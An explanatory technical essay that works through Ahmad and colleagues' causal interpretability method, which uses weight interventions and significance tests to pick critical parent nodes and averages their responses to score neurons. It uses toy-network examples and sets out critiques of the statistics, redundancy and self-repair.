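# Scoring a neuron's salience from the activations of its parent nodes

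## Saliency, parent nodes and interventions

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many of its methods explain an image classification by marking the parts of the image that mattered to it. Others score a hidden neuron using the signals it receives from selected neurons in the previous layer. The clearest version of this idea comes from Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, presented at the 2024 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV). The paper combines two older tools, the saliency map and the statistics of cause and effect.

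### A small network

A neural network consists of layers of nodes, and each node holds a number. For example, a toy network that sorts two-pixel images into cats and dogs might have three hidden nodes, A, B and C, between the pixels and the two outputs. One image has pixels of brightness 2 and 1. Every connection has a weight, a number set by training. A node sends its value times the weight along each connection, and we call this product a response. The receiving node adds up the responses it gets, plus a constant of its own called the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinearity, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the node's activation, which it passes on to the next layer.

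| Node | Responses received | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 1 and 1 × (−1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 × 0.5 and 1 × 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 × (−1) and 1 × 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Cat output | 1 × 3, 2 × 1 and 0 × (−2) | 0 | 5 | none |
| Dog output | 1 × (−1), 2 × 2 and 0 × 1 | 0 | 3 | none |

The outputs have no ReLU. Their raw scores (5 for cat, 3 for dog) are called logits, and a final softmax step converts them into probabilities, about 88% for cat. A node is a parent of every node in the next layer that receives its signal, and those nodes are its children. So A, B and C are parents of the cat output and children of the pixels.

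Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same arithmetic to maps instead of single numbers. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that slides across a map and gives one response at every position. Each of the layer's output maps is a channel. A child channel typically has a separate filter for each parent channel. It adds the filtered maps position by position, adds its bias and applies the nonlinearity. Ahmad and colleagues count each channel as one node, just as they do each neuron in a fully connected layer. LeNet, the small digit-recognition network they use as a running example, has 6 nodes in its first convolutional layer and 84 in its last hidden layer.

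### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an array with the same shape as the input that scores each pixel's relevance to one output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast an output such as the cat logit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In the toy network, the gradient is 3.5 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, and the map shows these two numbers as colours.

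*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) says that such maps could help engineers debug a model or uncover a bias it has learned, and might satisfy a regulator who demands reasons. The maps also take little compute. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, describes how researchers in the 1990s could still extract rules from a network's weights, and how that stopped working once networks grew. Fast visual methods filled the gap in the early 2010s.

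Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog with a book, which a network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, highlights only the area around the book. Grad-CAM may have failed here, or the network may really have used the book, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

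### The network as a causal graph

One way around this problem is to intervene on the network instead of inspecting pictures. Statisticians describe cause and effect with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables where each is a function of its parents and of outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. Drawing an arrow from every parent to each of its children produces a directed graph.

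Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, observed that an ordinary feedforward network already has this form. In their short proof, each neuron is a function of the neurons in the layer before it, back to the input, and the input depends on whatever in the world produced the picture. Ahmad and colleagues credit them with being the first to view a network this way, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite earlier work by Kocaoglu and others that modelled networks as causal graphs. They claim only the first causal approach to attribution, which means measuring the effect of an input feature on an output.

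The causal reading adds a precise notion of intervention. The do-operator, written do(x = 1), sets x to 1 regardless of the value its parents would have given it. This differs from observing that x = 1. In the toy network, A and B both rise when the first pixel gets brighter, so images with a high value at A will often have a high value at B too. An analyst who only observes the network may therefore credit A with something that B does. Forcing A to a value does not change B.

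Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied this to inputs. They generated sequences in which the first three numbers all carried the class label and trained a small recurrent network on them, to an accuracy of 98.94%. Their method gave the third number a score of zero even though it carried the label, so they checked the result by replacing each number in turn with noise and running a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed the network's prediction 1,956 times, replacing the second changed it 9 times, and replacing the third never changed it. The score therefore correctly described the network's behavior, though not the structure of the data. Integrated gradients, the saliency method they used for comparison, did not detect this.

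But they were only asking about the inputs and outputs, so they eliminated the hidden neurons by substitution, writing each output directly as a function of the inputs. This discards the part that interests anyone who wants to know what a hidden node does.

The same machinery works on hidden nodes, and on connections too. Ahmad and colleagues intervene on connections: they multiply a weight by some factor β, where β = 0 removes the connection and β = 1 leaves it alone. Remove both weights that leave A in the toy network, and the cat logit falls from 5 to 2 while the dog logit rises from 3 to 4. The treatment effect, the change in the output that the intervention causes, is −3 for cat and +1 for dog. (Cutting every connection out of A gives the same outputs as forcing A to zero. Cutting only the one that leads to the cat output would leave the dog logit at 3, and an intervention on the node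 itself cannot do that.)

One image proves little, so the next step is an average over many images of a class. A second cat image, with pixels 3 and 1, has a cat logit of 8.5, which drops to 2.5 without A's connections. The effect there is −6, and the mean over the two images is −4.5. In general form the average treatment effect is

E[y | do(z₁)] − E[y | do(z₀)],

where y is the output, z₁ stands for removing the connections, z₀ for doing nothing, and E for the average over the images. A negative value means that the class lost something when the node's signal disappeared. Mueller and colleagues define their corresponding measure, the indirect effect, as the normal run minus the altered one, so the sign flips between the two papers.

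The word "treatment" comes from medicine, where effects are hard to estimate because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. In a network, the effect can be measured directly, because the same image can go through both the intact network and the altered one. The difference between the two results is the effect for that image. Averaging over images is needed only to check whether the effect is typical of the class.

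### What Ahmad and colleagues set out to do

Ola Ahmad, Nicolas Béreux, Loïc Baret, Vahid Hashemi and Freddy Lecue wrote the paper. Hashemi is at the car maker Audi, and the other four did the work at Thales Digital Solutions, part of the French electronics group Thales. They posted a preprint in May 2023, before the WACV version. Both versions open with the same two criticisms of saliency methods.

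The more fundamental complaint is that saliency maps do not show how the neurons inside a network interact to reach a prediction. In the toy network, the first pixel has a gradient of 3.5, of which 3 runs through A and 0.5 through B. The map shows only the total, but someone who wants to repair the network needs to know how much runs through each.

They also complain that the maps pick up noise and spurious correlations, which can come from training (through biased images or overfitting, for instance) or from the mapping method. They illustrate this with a photograph of a white wolf that ResNet18, a standard image classifier, labelled as a Malamute. They write that the maps from five older methods are noisy or miss the animal, while their own marks a head and a body. This is weak evidence, because it is a single image that they chose and on which their own method does best. A deeper problem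 is that a map should leave out noise introduced by the mapping method but should show any spurious correlation the network has learned.

The proposed method identifies which parent nodes matter for a chosen class by removing each node's outgoing weights and testing whether the class output changes significantly. It then scores a node in the next layer by the average response it receives from those parents, instead of drawing a single saliency map from all activations.

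Ahmad and colleagues drew inspiration for the method from neuroscience. They compare a weight to a switch whose purpose you can learn by flipping it and seeing what changes in the system. They write in the preprint that, as far as they know, few people had tried to explain networks by manipulating weights. They intend the method for experts who debug and improve models, and say they did not design it to produce explanations for anyone else.

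### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Ahmad and colleagues judge explanations by their faithfulness and stability. Either is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a human.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take faithfulness to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a public image collection, had a watermark in the lower left corner. A classifier learned to identify horses by the watermark and failed without it, as *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the watermark. The map looks broken to a viewer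 who expects to see a horse, but *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a single such map can be enough to expose the classifier's fault.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of colour and uses no classifier, on photographs. Its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, kept producing the same picture even after the network had lost everything it had learned. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, as they should. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still cites this test to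 support the claim that a method whose output stays the same under random weights explains nothing about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. There is no settled way to measure that degree. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness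 an open validation problem.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a tiny alteration that would change its gradient map as much as possible. The alteration they found is barely visible, and the classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, but the two maps were very different. This is good reason to distrust at least one of the maps, though it doesn't quite prove that either is wrong, because a network can reach nearly the same probability through different computations.

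*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) notes that the most stable explanation is one that never changes. A method that gives every image the same map, however nonsensical, is therefore unaffected by any perturbation. A correct explanation also sometimes has to be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that sends an input with the value 2.99 down one branch and an input with 3.01 down another, where the tree may use entirely different features. Correct explanations of those two decisions should differ sharply, even though the inputs are nearly identical.

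Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same worry about their own criterion, asking whether an explanation should be stable if the model is not. They think it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation at least as stable as the model, but someone tracing an output to its exact causes to debug the model should probably accept the unstable artefacts as part of the answer. Ahmad and colleagues write for people debugging models, so by this reasoning a good stability result should count less in their favour than a good faithfulness result.

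## Choosing the parent nodes by intervening on their weights

Ahmad and colleagues have to find the parents that matter before they can average those parents' responses. Their Algorithm 1 does this for one class at a time, starting at the class output and moving down one layer per round. It takes a trained network, images of the class and the network's logits for those images. It returns one list of the critical nodes with their connections and another of the harmful nodes.

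### From the class output down

Suppose the network is LeNet and the class is the digit 3. The algorithm takes the 84 nodes of the last hidden layer, fc2, one at a time:

1. It multiplies the weight from the parent to the output by β, which is 0 by default, and leaves every other weight alone.
2. It runs all the images of threes through the altered network and subtracts the original logit for 3 from the new one. This gives one treatment effect per image.
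3. It tests whether the mean of these effects differs from zero, at a significance level α of 0.05.
4. It lists the parent as critical if the mean is significantly negative, and as harmful if the mean is significantly positive, because the class then did better without it. A parent that fails the test goes on neither list.

The critical nodes in fc2 then become the targets of the next round. A node in fc1, the layer below, is a parent of all 84 nodes in fc2, but the algorithm cuts only its connections to the targets. It cuts these all at once and again measures the change in the logit for 3. The algorithm repeats this process down to the first hidden layer.

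Ahmad and colleagues restrict the cuts to the targets because, they write, manipulating every possible connection in a large network takes too much computation. Testing each connection separately would, but the algorithm tests a parent's connections together, and one run of the network takes about the same amount of computation whether it cuts 13 connections or 84.

The restriction also changes what the effect measures. In the toy network from the previous section, nodes A, B and C feed the cat output with weights 3, 1 and −2, and C is inactive on both cat images. Suppose A and B are the targets and the pixels are the parent layer (Algorithm 1 itself would stop before the input). On the first cat image, cutting the first pixel's connections to A and B lowers the cat logit from 5 to 1, so the algorithm would report an effect of −4. Cutting the pixel's connection to C as well gives −6, because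 the pixel was keeping C below zero, and C lowers the cat logit when it is active.

### LeNet's graphs for 3 and 8

In the supplement, Ahmad and colleagues list the critical nodes they found in LeNet for two digits. The table shows the number of these nodes in each layer, alongside the layer sizes of the standard LeNet.

| Layer | Nodes | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Critical for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
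| conv1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| conv2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| fc1 | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| fc2 | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 |

Both digits use the same three channels in conv1 (numbers 0, 2 and 4), and all four of the conv2 channels for 8 are also critical for 3. It makes sense that early layers overlap most, since every digit is made of strokes and edges. But the two digits also share five nodes in fc2 and three in fc1, while random selections of the same sizes would share about two and about one. Two digits are thin evidence, but this suggests that some critical nodes are not specific to their class.

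The search runs the images through an altered network once for every node, so its running time grows with the size of the network. With 100 images of one class on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, LeNet took 23 seconds on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the small version of ConvNeXt took 19 minutes, ResNet18 35 minutes, MobileNetV2 44 minutes and ResNet50V2 2 hours and 54 minutes. These times are reasonable for debugging one class, but building graphs for all thousand ImageNet classes with ResNet50V2 would take about four months on the same card.

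For MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt, Ahmad and colleagues also skip the 10% of weights in each layer whose size is closest to the layer's mean. They reason that these weights are probably similar, so intervening on all of them wastes time. This is an odd choice, because two connections with similar weights can carry very different signals if their parents respond to different things, and a weight of average size is not negligible. Skipping them also saves little time.

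### What the significance test measures

The rest of the method depends on step 3, so it is worth working out what that test responds to. In the last hidden layer this takes only a little algebra. The logit is a sum of responses plus a bias, so removing the connection from a parent with activation aᵢ on image i and weight w changes the logit by exactly −w·aᵢ. A t-test divides the mean of the effects by its standard error, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images n. The weight appears in both the mean and the standard deviation, and its size cancels:

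t = −(sign of w) × √n × ā / s,

where ā is the parent's mean activation over the images and s is the standard deviation of that activation.

The toy network shows how strange the consequence is. Removing A costs the cat logit 4.5 on average over the two cat images, as before, and removing B costs 2.25 (2 on one image and 2.5 on the other). A matters twice as much, but t is −3 for A and −9 for B, because B's activation varies less. (Two images are too few for either to be significant. With twenty, ten like each, both would pass easily.)

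If the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, the sign of t depends only on the sign of the weight. A parent that fires reliably enough is critical if its weight is positive and harmful if its weight is negative. It doesn't have to fire often to meet the threshold. With 100 images, a node that fires equally strongly on just four of them and is silent on the other 96 has a t of about 2.03 in absolute value, which is above the threshold of 1.98.

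A node that fires at the same strength on every image gets a very large t because its activation hardly varies, but it acts like an extra bias and carries no information about the class. Using zero as the intervention value is part of the problem. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) notes that researchers generally don't consider setting a component to zero principled unless zero is its default value. The usual alternative is to set the component to its average over many ordinary inputs, which has no effect when the node is constant.

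This version of the test doesn't fit the 13 critical nodes out of 84 very well. If about half the weights into the output for 3 are positive and most nodes fire on at least a few threes, the test should find around 40 critical nodes. Thirteen is possible if most of fc2 outputs zero on threes, which happens in ReLU networks. Ahmad and colleagues don't say which nonlinearity their LeNet has, and older versions use one that allows negative activations. Negative activations would change which nodes count as critical, but the size of the weight would still cancel.

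Ahmad and colleagues may instead have run the test described in their supplement, which takes into account the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph". On a natural reading, this test compares each node's effect with the spread of effects across all the parents in the layer. The weight's size would then matter a great deal, since a node would have to stand out from its neighbours, and A would beat B. This reading doesn't easily explain the number 13 either. If the effects followed a bell curve and the test used their raw spread, only about two of 84 nodes would fall in the lower tail. A test that pooled the spread and then divided it by √n could give 13, but it could also give many other numbers. The two readings select different nodes, so anyone who wants to reproduce the graphs first has to find out which test was used.

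In the preprint, Ahmad and colleagues used a z-test, reasoning that with many samples the effects under the null hypothesis are approximately Gaussian. The published paper uses a two-sided t-test, which allows for the standard deviation being an estimate. The change makes almost no difference with 100 images, where the threshold is 1.96 for the z-test and 1.98 for the t-test. Both versions also write the criterion as a probability below α that the effect is zero, but a p-value is the probability of seeing effects at least this far from zero if the true mean were zero.

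The number of images matters much more than the choice between t and z. Because t grows with √n, a mean effect of a tenth of a standard deviation fails the significance test with 100 images and passes with 400, so the same network gets a bigger graph as the sample grows. Ahmad and colleagues use one part of each validation set to find the graphs and the other to evaluate explanations. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the graphs for the big networks presumably come from fewer than 50 images each, and the 100 images in the timing runs must have come from somewhere else. Graphs from 25 and 100 images are not directly comparable, even for the same class and network.

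The number of tests is also a problem. If no node in fc2 had any effect, 84 tests at the 5% level would still produce about four significant results, two of them on the critical side. A layer of 512 channels, the size of ResNet18's last one, would produce about 26. Ola Ahmad and colleagues write that their procedure controls this kind of error but mention no correction for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known 2009 demonstration of this error, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because nobody had corrected for the thousands of comparisons. Correcting is easy and need not eliminate many findings. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Areeb Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested 81 components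 of language models while holding the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and 68 of them passed.

In LeNet's last hidden layer, though, false positives are probably not the main worry. A ReLU node with a non-zero weight has a non-zero mean effect if it fires on any of the images. If it never fires, its effects are all exactly zero and it can't pass the test. The null hypothesis is therefore false for nearly every active node, and rejecting it gives little information. In earlier layers, a parent can help the class on some images and hurt it on others, so its true mean effect can be near zero and the correction starts to matter.

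*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a stricter comparison in which the whole analysis is repeated on a network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. By the algebra above, the per-node version of Ahmad and colleagues' test would find many critical nodes in an untrained LeNet, because random weights are positive about half the time and many nodes would therefore fire. Those nodes would really affect the output, but the test wouldn't distinguish a learned mechanism from an accident of initialisation. Ahmad and colleagues don't report running this comparison, which would take less than a minute with LeNet.

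### Weakening the weights instead of removing them

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether their graphs depend on the strength of the intervention. They ran the search 1,000 times on ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt, weakening connections instead of removing them. They drew β at random from a range 0.02 wide and moved the centre of that range every ten runs, from about 0.01 up to 0.5, so the mildest interventions left half the signal in place. They counted how often the search identified each node as critical. Of the nodes identified in any run, between 98% and 100% were identified in every run. They conclude that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy and that the method is not sensitive to the choice of intervention.

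For the last hidden layer, the result was inevitable. Multiplying the weight by β changes the logit by −(1 − β)·w·aᵢ, so every effect shrinks by the same factor, 1 − β. The mean and standard deviation of the effects shrink by that factor too, so t does not change. With a fixed β and the same images, each node must get the same verdict in all 1,000 runs. Drawing a new β for each image would barely alter this, since 1 − β only ranges from 0.49 to 0.51 at the mildest setting. The same holds if the test uses a spread pooled across the layer, provided that all nodes share one β.

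In deeper layers the experiment is somewhat informative, because a ReLU lies between the parent and the logit. If we halve the first pixel's weights to A and B in the toy network instead of cutting them, the cat logit on the first cat image falls by 3.5. This is nearly as much as the 4 it loses when we cut them, because A has already dropped to zero at the halfway point. On the second image, halving lowers the logit by 5.25 and cutting lowers it by 7.5. So t is −3.3 with the connections cut and −5.0 with them halved. A shift like this could move a node near the threshold to the other side, and it is mildly reassuring that so few moved. But wherever the intervention leaves the same ReLUs on and off, the network is linear and β cancels again, so some of the agreement in deeper layers is automatic too.

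The 1,000 runs also don't test the more obvious sources of variation. I would be more persuaded if the graphs stayed much the same with a fresh sample of images from the same class, or after a second training run of the same architecture.

Graded interventions can show whether a component responds in proportion to a change or switches on at some point, which a single deletion can't. Areeb Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in one or two important neurons of a language model by measured amounts and recorded how much each later component then contributed to the answer. A straight line fitted to three amounts predicted the contributions at amounts in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ola Ahmad and colleagues had the data for a response curve at every β, but they reported only whether each node passed.

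### Redundant nodes

A cleaner test would still examine one parent at a time. Mueller argues that this is a general weakness of methods that explain a behavior by removing things and looking for a difference. In an example he borrows from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only Suzy's rock is removed or if only Billy's is, so by this method neither rock broke the bottle.

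Networks seem to have many redundant neurons. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Dalvi and others that grouped similar neurons and could remove many of them without loss of performance. If two parents can each push a child close to its maximum on their own, removing one makes little difference, so a search that tests one node at a time may drop both.

This does not affect Algorithm 1 in the last hidden layer. The logit has no maximum, so removing either of two parents that serve the same function shows that parent's full effect. Mueller similarly concedes that when several components of a network cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each remains discoverable. He also says that nobody has yet demonstrated truly simultaneous redundancy in large language models.

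More can go wrong below the last layer. A ReLU's output has no upper limit, but it can't fall below zero, and several parents can together hold a child there. Suppose that two pixels of the toy network were each enough to keep C silent. Cutting one pixel's connection to C would change nothing, but cutting both would let C fire and lower the cat logit. Algorithm 1 would not even make these cuts, because removing a silent node has no effect and so C never becomes a target. This kind of search can't credit a node for keeping a harmful node silent, which is why the algorithm earlier missed part of the first pixel's role and reported −4 instead of −6.

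Interventions distinguish nodes that affect the output from nodes that are only correlated with it, but they don't help when two correlated nodes both affect the output and either can substitute for the other. Ahmad and colleagues were therefore half right when they claimed in the preprint that causal inference and path interventions make neuron-importance methods less sensitive to correlated neurons. The claim no longer appears in the published paper's conclusion.

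Testing every combination of nodes is infeasible, since fc2 alone has 2⁸⁴ subsets. Testing pairs is feasible in a small network. The 3,486 pairs in fc2 would take about six minutes at LeNet's reported speed, although fc1 would be the more interesting layer to test, for the reason above. Mueller suggests an approach that takes less computation, which is to turn on inactive nodes as well as removing active ones. Forcing C to 1 in the toy network lowers the cat logit by 2, so this test would detect C immediately.

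Mueller argues against accepting a few missed nodes in exchange for a fast search, because the misses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss those kinds. He accepts that a partly redundant node still shows a reduced effect rather than none, but points out that researchers then apply a threshold to keep or discard each node, so they can still miss it. Ahmad and colleagues apply such a threshold, with α = 0.05.

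### Effects that don't carry from layer to layer

Mueller's other objection is that the last event in a chain of causes need not depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, so he ducks, and because he ducks he survives. Each step depends on the one before, but his survival does not depend on the boulder, since he would have lived without it. In a causal graph with several layers, a reader can easily follow the arrows from a conv1 channel up to the digit and wrongly assume that the digit must depend on that channel.

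In the toy network, the second pixel suppresses A and is all that keeps B, which is critical for cat, active on the first cat image. Cutting the pixel's connections to A and B lowers B from 2 to 0 and raises A from 1 to 2. The fall in B subtracts 2 from the cat logit and the rise in A adds 3, so the logit goes up by 1 and the algorithm lists the pixel as harmful. If A's weight to the cat output were 2 instead of 3, the two changes would cancel and the algorithm would put the pixel on neither list, even though B depends on it.

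Ahmad and colleagues avoid the crude form of the error by testing each critical node, at any depth, for its effect on the class logit instead of inferring that effect by chaining. But their top-down search still relies on the assumption that important nodes in a lower layer act through the nodes already selected above them. If an fc1 node works through twenty fc2 nodes that each failed the test, the algorithm never cuts those connections, so it doesn't measure their effect. And because it cuts all the connections from a parent to the targets together, an edge in the finished graph doesn't show that the parent matters to that particular child.

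Mueller gives conditions under which, if one node affects a second and the second affects a third, the first must also affect the third. One sufficient set requires that the second node lie on every path from the first to the third, and that the first be able to set the second to any of its values. Single neurons almost never satisfy this, because paths can also go through the other neurons in the layer. In a network without skip connections, a whole layer does lie on every path. A group of 13 nodes out of 84 covers more paths than a single neuron but not all of them.

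Mueller also shows that a search can miss dependencies between components when it keeps only those that affect the final output. Other researchers had mapped how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. Their map contained a component in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component as the target instead of the model's answer and found a chain below it: detectors for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. In LeNet, measuring effects on a critical fc2 node as well as on the predicted digit would likewise show how that node does its job. This produces a larger graph, and Mueller admits that keeping every local dependency would make it unreadable.

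### Compensation after a removal

Removing one node from a language model often changes how other nodes behave, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the term self-repair for cases where later components compensate for a disturbance earlier in the same run. For instance, one component of GPT-2 Small lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When the components promoting that word are removed, this one stops lowering its score, so the score falls less than expected. This mechanism accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one setting that the researchers studied.

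Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, conclude that self-repair makes removing a component an unreliable measure of its role. If the network fully repairs the loss, it is unclear whether the component was irrelevant or important but replaceable. They also partly defend removal, because someone tracing a mechanism only needs to know which components are important. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest when repair reduces their measured effect by a good fraction. This defence is weaker for borderline components, and repair is sometimes complete or even overshoots.

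I think the defence also fits Ahmad and colleagues' method less well than it fits a ranking by effect size. The per-node test depends on how steady the effect is from image to image. If the network compensates on only some images, the mean effect falls and its variance rises, and both changes make the node more likely to fail.

Areeb Ahmad and colleagues give a more recent account of where the compensation comes from. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 68 later components that responded reliably to these neurons, 52 opposed their effect. These 52 already opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from the main neurons. Weakening that signal reduced this opposition, which produced the compensation without any component having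 to switch on.

If image classifiers contain such counterweights, Algorithm 1 would tend to list them as harmful, because removing one raises the class output. Calling them noise would be a mistake, since they would help the network regulate the class. This is speculation, because all of the evidence comes from language models, whose architecture differs from that of convolutional classifiers. Compensation could occur in any layer below the last hidden layer, but not in the last hidden layer itself, because no node there lies between the removed connection and the logit.

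The procedure in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) would be a direct way to look for it. The procedure removes a set of components already known to matter, then retests the rest to see which have gained importance. For LeNet, that would mean silencing the eight critical nodes in fc1 and rerunning the test on the other 112.

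## Averaging the parents' responses into a score

Once the search has found the critical parents, scoring a child takes one line of arithmetic. Ahmad and colleagues give it as their equation 3:

sᵢ = (1/J) × Σⱼ f(wⱼᵢ, aⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of child i, aⱼ is the activation of parent j in the previous layer, and wⱼᵢ is the weight or filter on the connection between them. The function f computes the parent's response by multiplying aⱼ and wⱼᵢ for a neuron, or convolving them for a channel. The sum includes only the J critical parents, so the score is the average response the child receives from them.

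J has no subscript for the child because the search selects one set of parents for all the targets in a layer. In LeNet's graph for the digit 3, all eight critical channels in conv2 have the same three parents in conv1, so J is 3 for each of them.

### The score and the forward pass

The network does nearly the same calculation whenever it processes an image. It adds up the responses from all n parents and then adds the bias bᵢ, which gives the pre-activation zᵢ. If we separate the critical parents from the rest, we get

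zᵢ = J × sᵢ + rᵢ + bᵢ,

where rᵢ is the total response from the parents that the search left out. If it left none out, rᵢ is zero and J equals n, so

sᵢ = (zᵢ − bᵢ) / n.

When every parent is kept, the score is the pre-activation minus the bias, divided by the number of parents. The network already does this arithmetic, so the method adds only the choice of parents. A score can therefore be no better than the search that selects them, and because it is unclear which significance test Ahmad and colleagues ran, every score they report is uncertain too.

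For example, suppose a child has a bias of 0.1 and four parents, and the search has listed the first and fourth parents as critical.

| Parent | Activation | Weight | Response | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1.0 | no |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | yes |

The four responses add up to 1.2, so the pre-activation is 1.3. The average over all four parents is 0.3, while the average over the two critical parents is 1.1, nearly four times as high, although the network is the same. Leaving out the second parent's −1.0 raises the total from 1.2 to 2.2, and dividing by two instead of four doubles the result. Averaging over only the critical parents may suit someone who wants to know which signals support the class, but explaining why the child's pre-activation is 1.3 requires the second parent too.

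### Scores for channels

A channel's response is a map. At each position, the network multiplies every weight in the filter by the number beneath it and adds up the products, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau write out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). A 2 × 2 filter fits into a 3 × 3 map in four places, so the response is a 2 × 2 map. The table gives an example with two parents, P and Q. Slashes separate the rows of each map.

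| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | 1 2 0 / 0 1 3 / 2 0 1 | 0 1 4 / 2 0 1 / 1 3 0 |
| Filter | 1 0 / 0 1 | 0 −1 / 1 0 |
| Response | 2 5 / 0 2 | 1 −4 / 1 2 |

P's filter adds the top left and bottom right numbers of each patch, so its response in the top right corner is 2 + 3 = 5. Q's filter subtracts the top right number from the bottom left one, which gives 0 − 4 = −4 in the same corner.

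If both parents are critical, the score map has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) and peaks at the bottom right. If only P is critical, the score map is P's response, which peaks at the top right. The choice of parents therefore determines the location of the map's peak as well as the size of its values.

If the child has a bias of −2 and a ReLU, its pre-activations are 1 −1 / −1 2 and its activations are 1 0 / 0 2. The map from P alone peaks in the top right corner, where the child passes nothing on to the next layer. This can happen because equation 3 leaves out the response from Q, the bias and the ReLU.

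### Cancellation, division and missing terms

Responses can still cancel when the sum includes only critical parents. The search tests a parent's connections together, so a parent can count as critical because it helps one child, even if it sends a strong negative response to another. A child that receives 5 from one critical parent and −5 from another scores zero, the same as a child that receives nothing.

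Dividing by J also has some odd effects. The third parent in the neuron example sends nothing, but if the search had listed it as critical, the score would have dropped from 1.1 to 0.73. A child that receives 0.6 from each of eight parents scores only 0.6, even though its total of 4.8 is more than twice the 2.2 in the example. Scores can be compared safely within one layer of one graph, where J is the same for every child, but not between layers or classes. In LeNet, a critical node in fc1 has eight parents in the graph for 3 and four in the graph for 8, so the same total response gives it half the score in the graph for 3.

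In some layers of MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt, each child channel receives a signal from exactly one parent. Ahmad and colleagues define J as the number of parents connected to the child, so J is 1 in those layers and there is nothing to average.

The equation also omits ResNet18's batch normalisation and skip connection. ResNet18's convolutions have no bias. Instead, batch normalisation follows each one and, in a trained network, multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. The multiplier is the same for all the parents of a child, so leaving it out doesn't change the pattern of that child's map, except that a negative multiplier would invert it. But different children have different multipliers, so leaving them out changes how much each child counts when someone compares or combines them. The skip connection adds a copy of the signal from two convolutions earlier after the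 last convolution, before ResNet18 applies the ReLU.

### Where the class enters

Equation 3 has no term for the class, so the class affects the result only through the lists of critical nodes. This effect can be small. In LeNet, the graphs for 3 and 8 share four conv2 channels, and for each of these channels, a given image has the same score map for both classes.

The maps for conv1 involve even less selection. MNIST images are greyscale, so each conv1 channel has one parent, the image itself. J is therefore 1, and the score map is the filter's output without the bias term. The search determined which conv1 channels to display but did not affect their maps.

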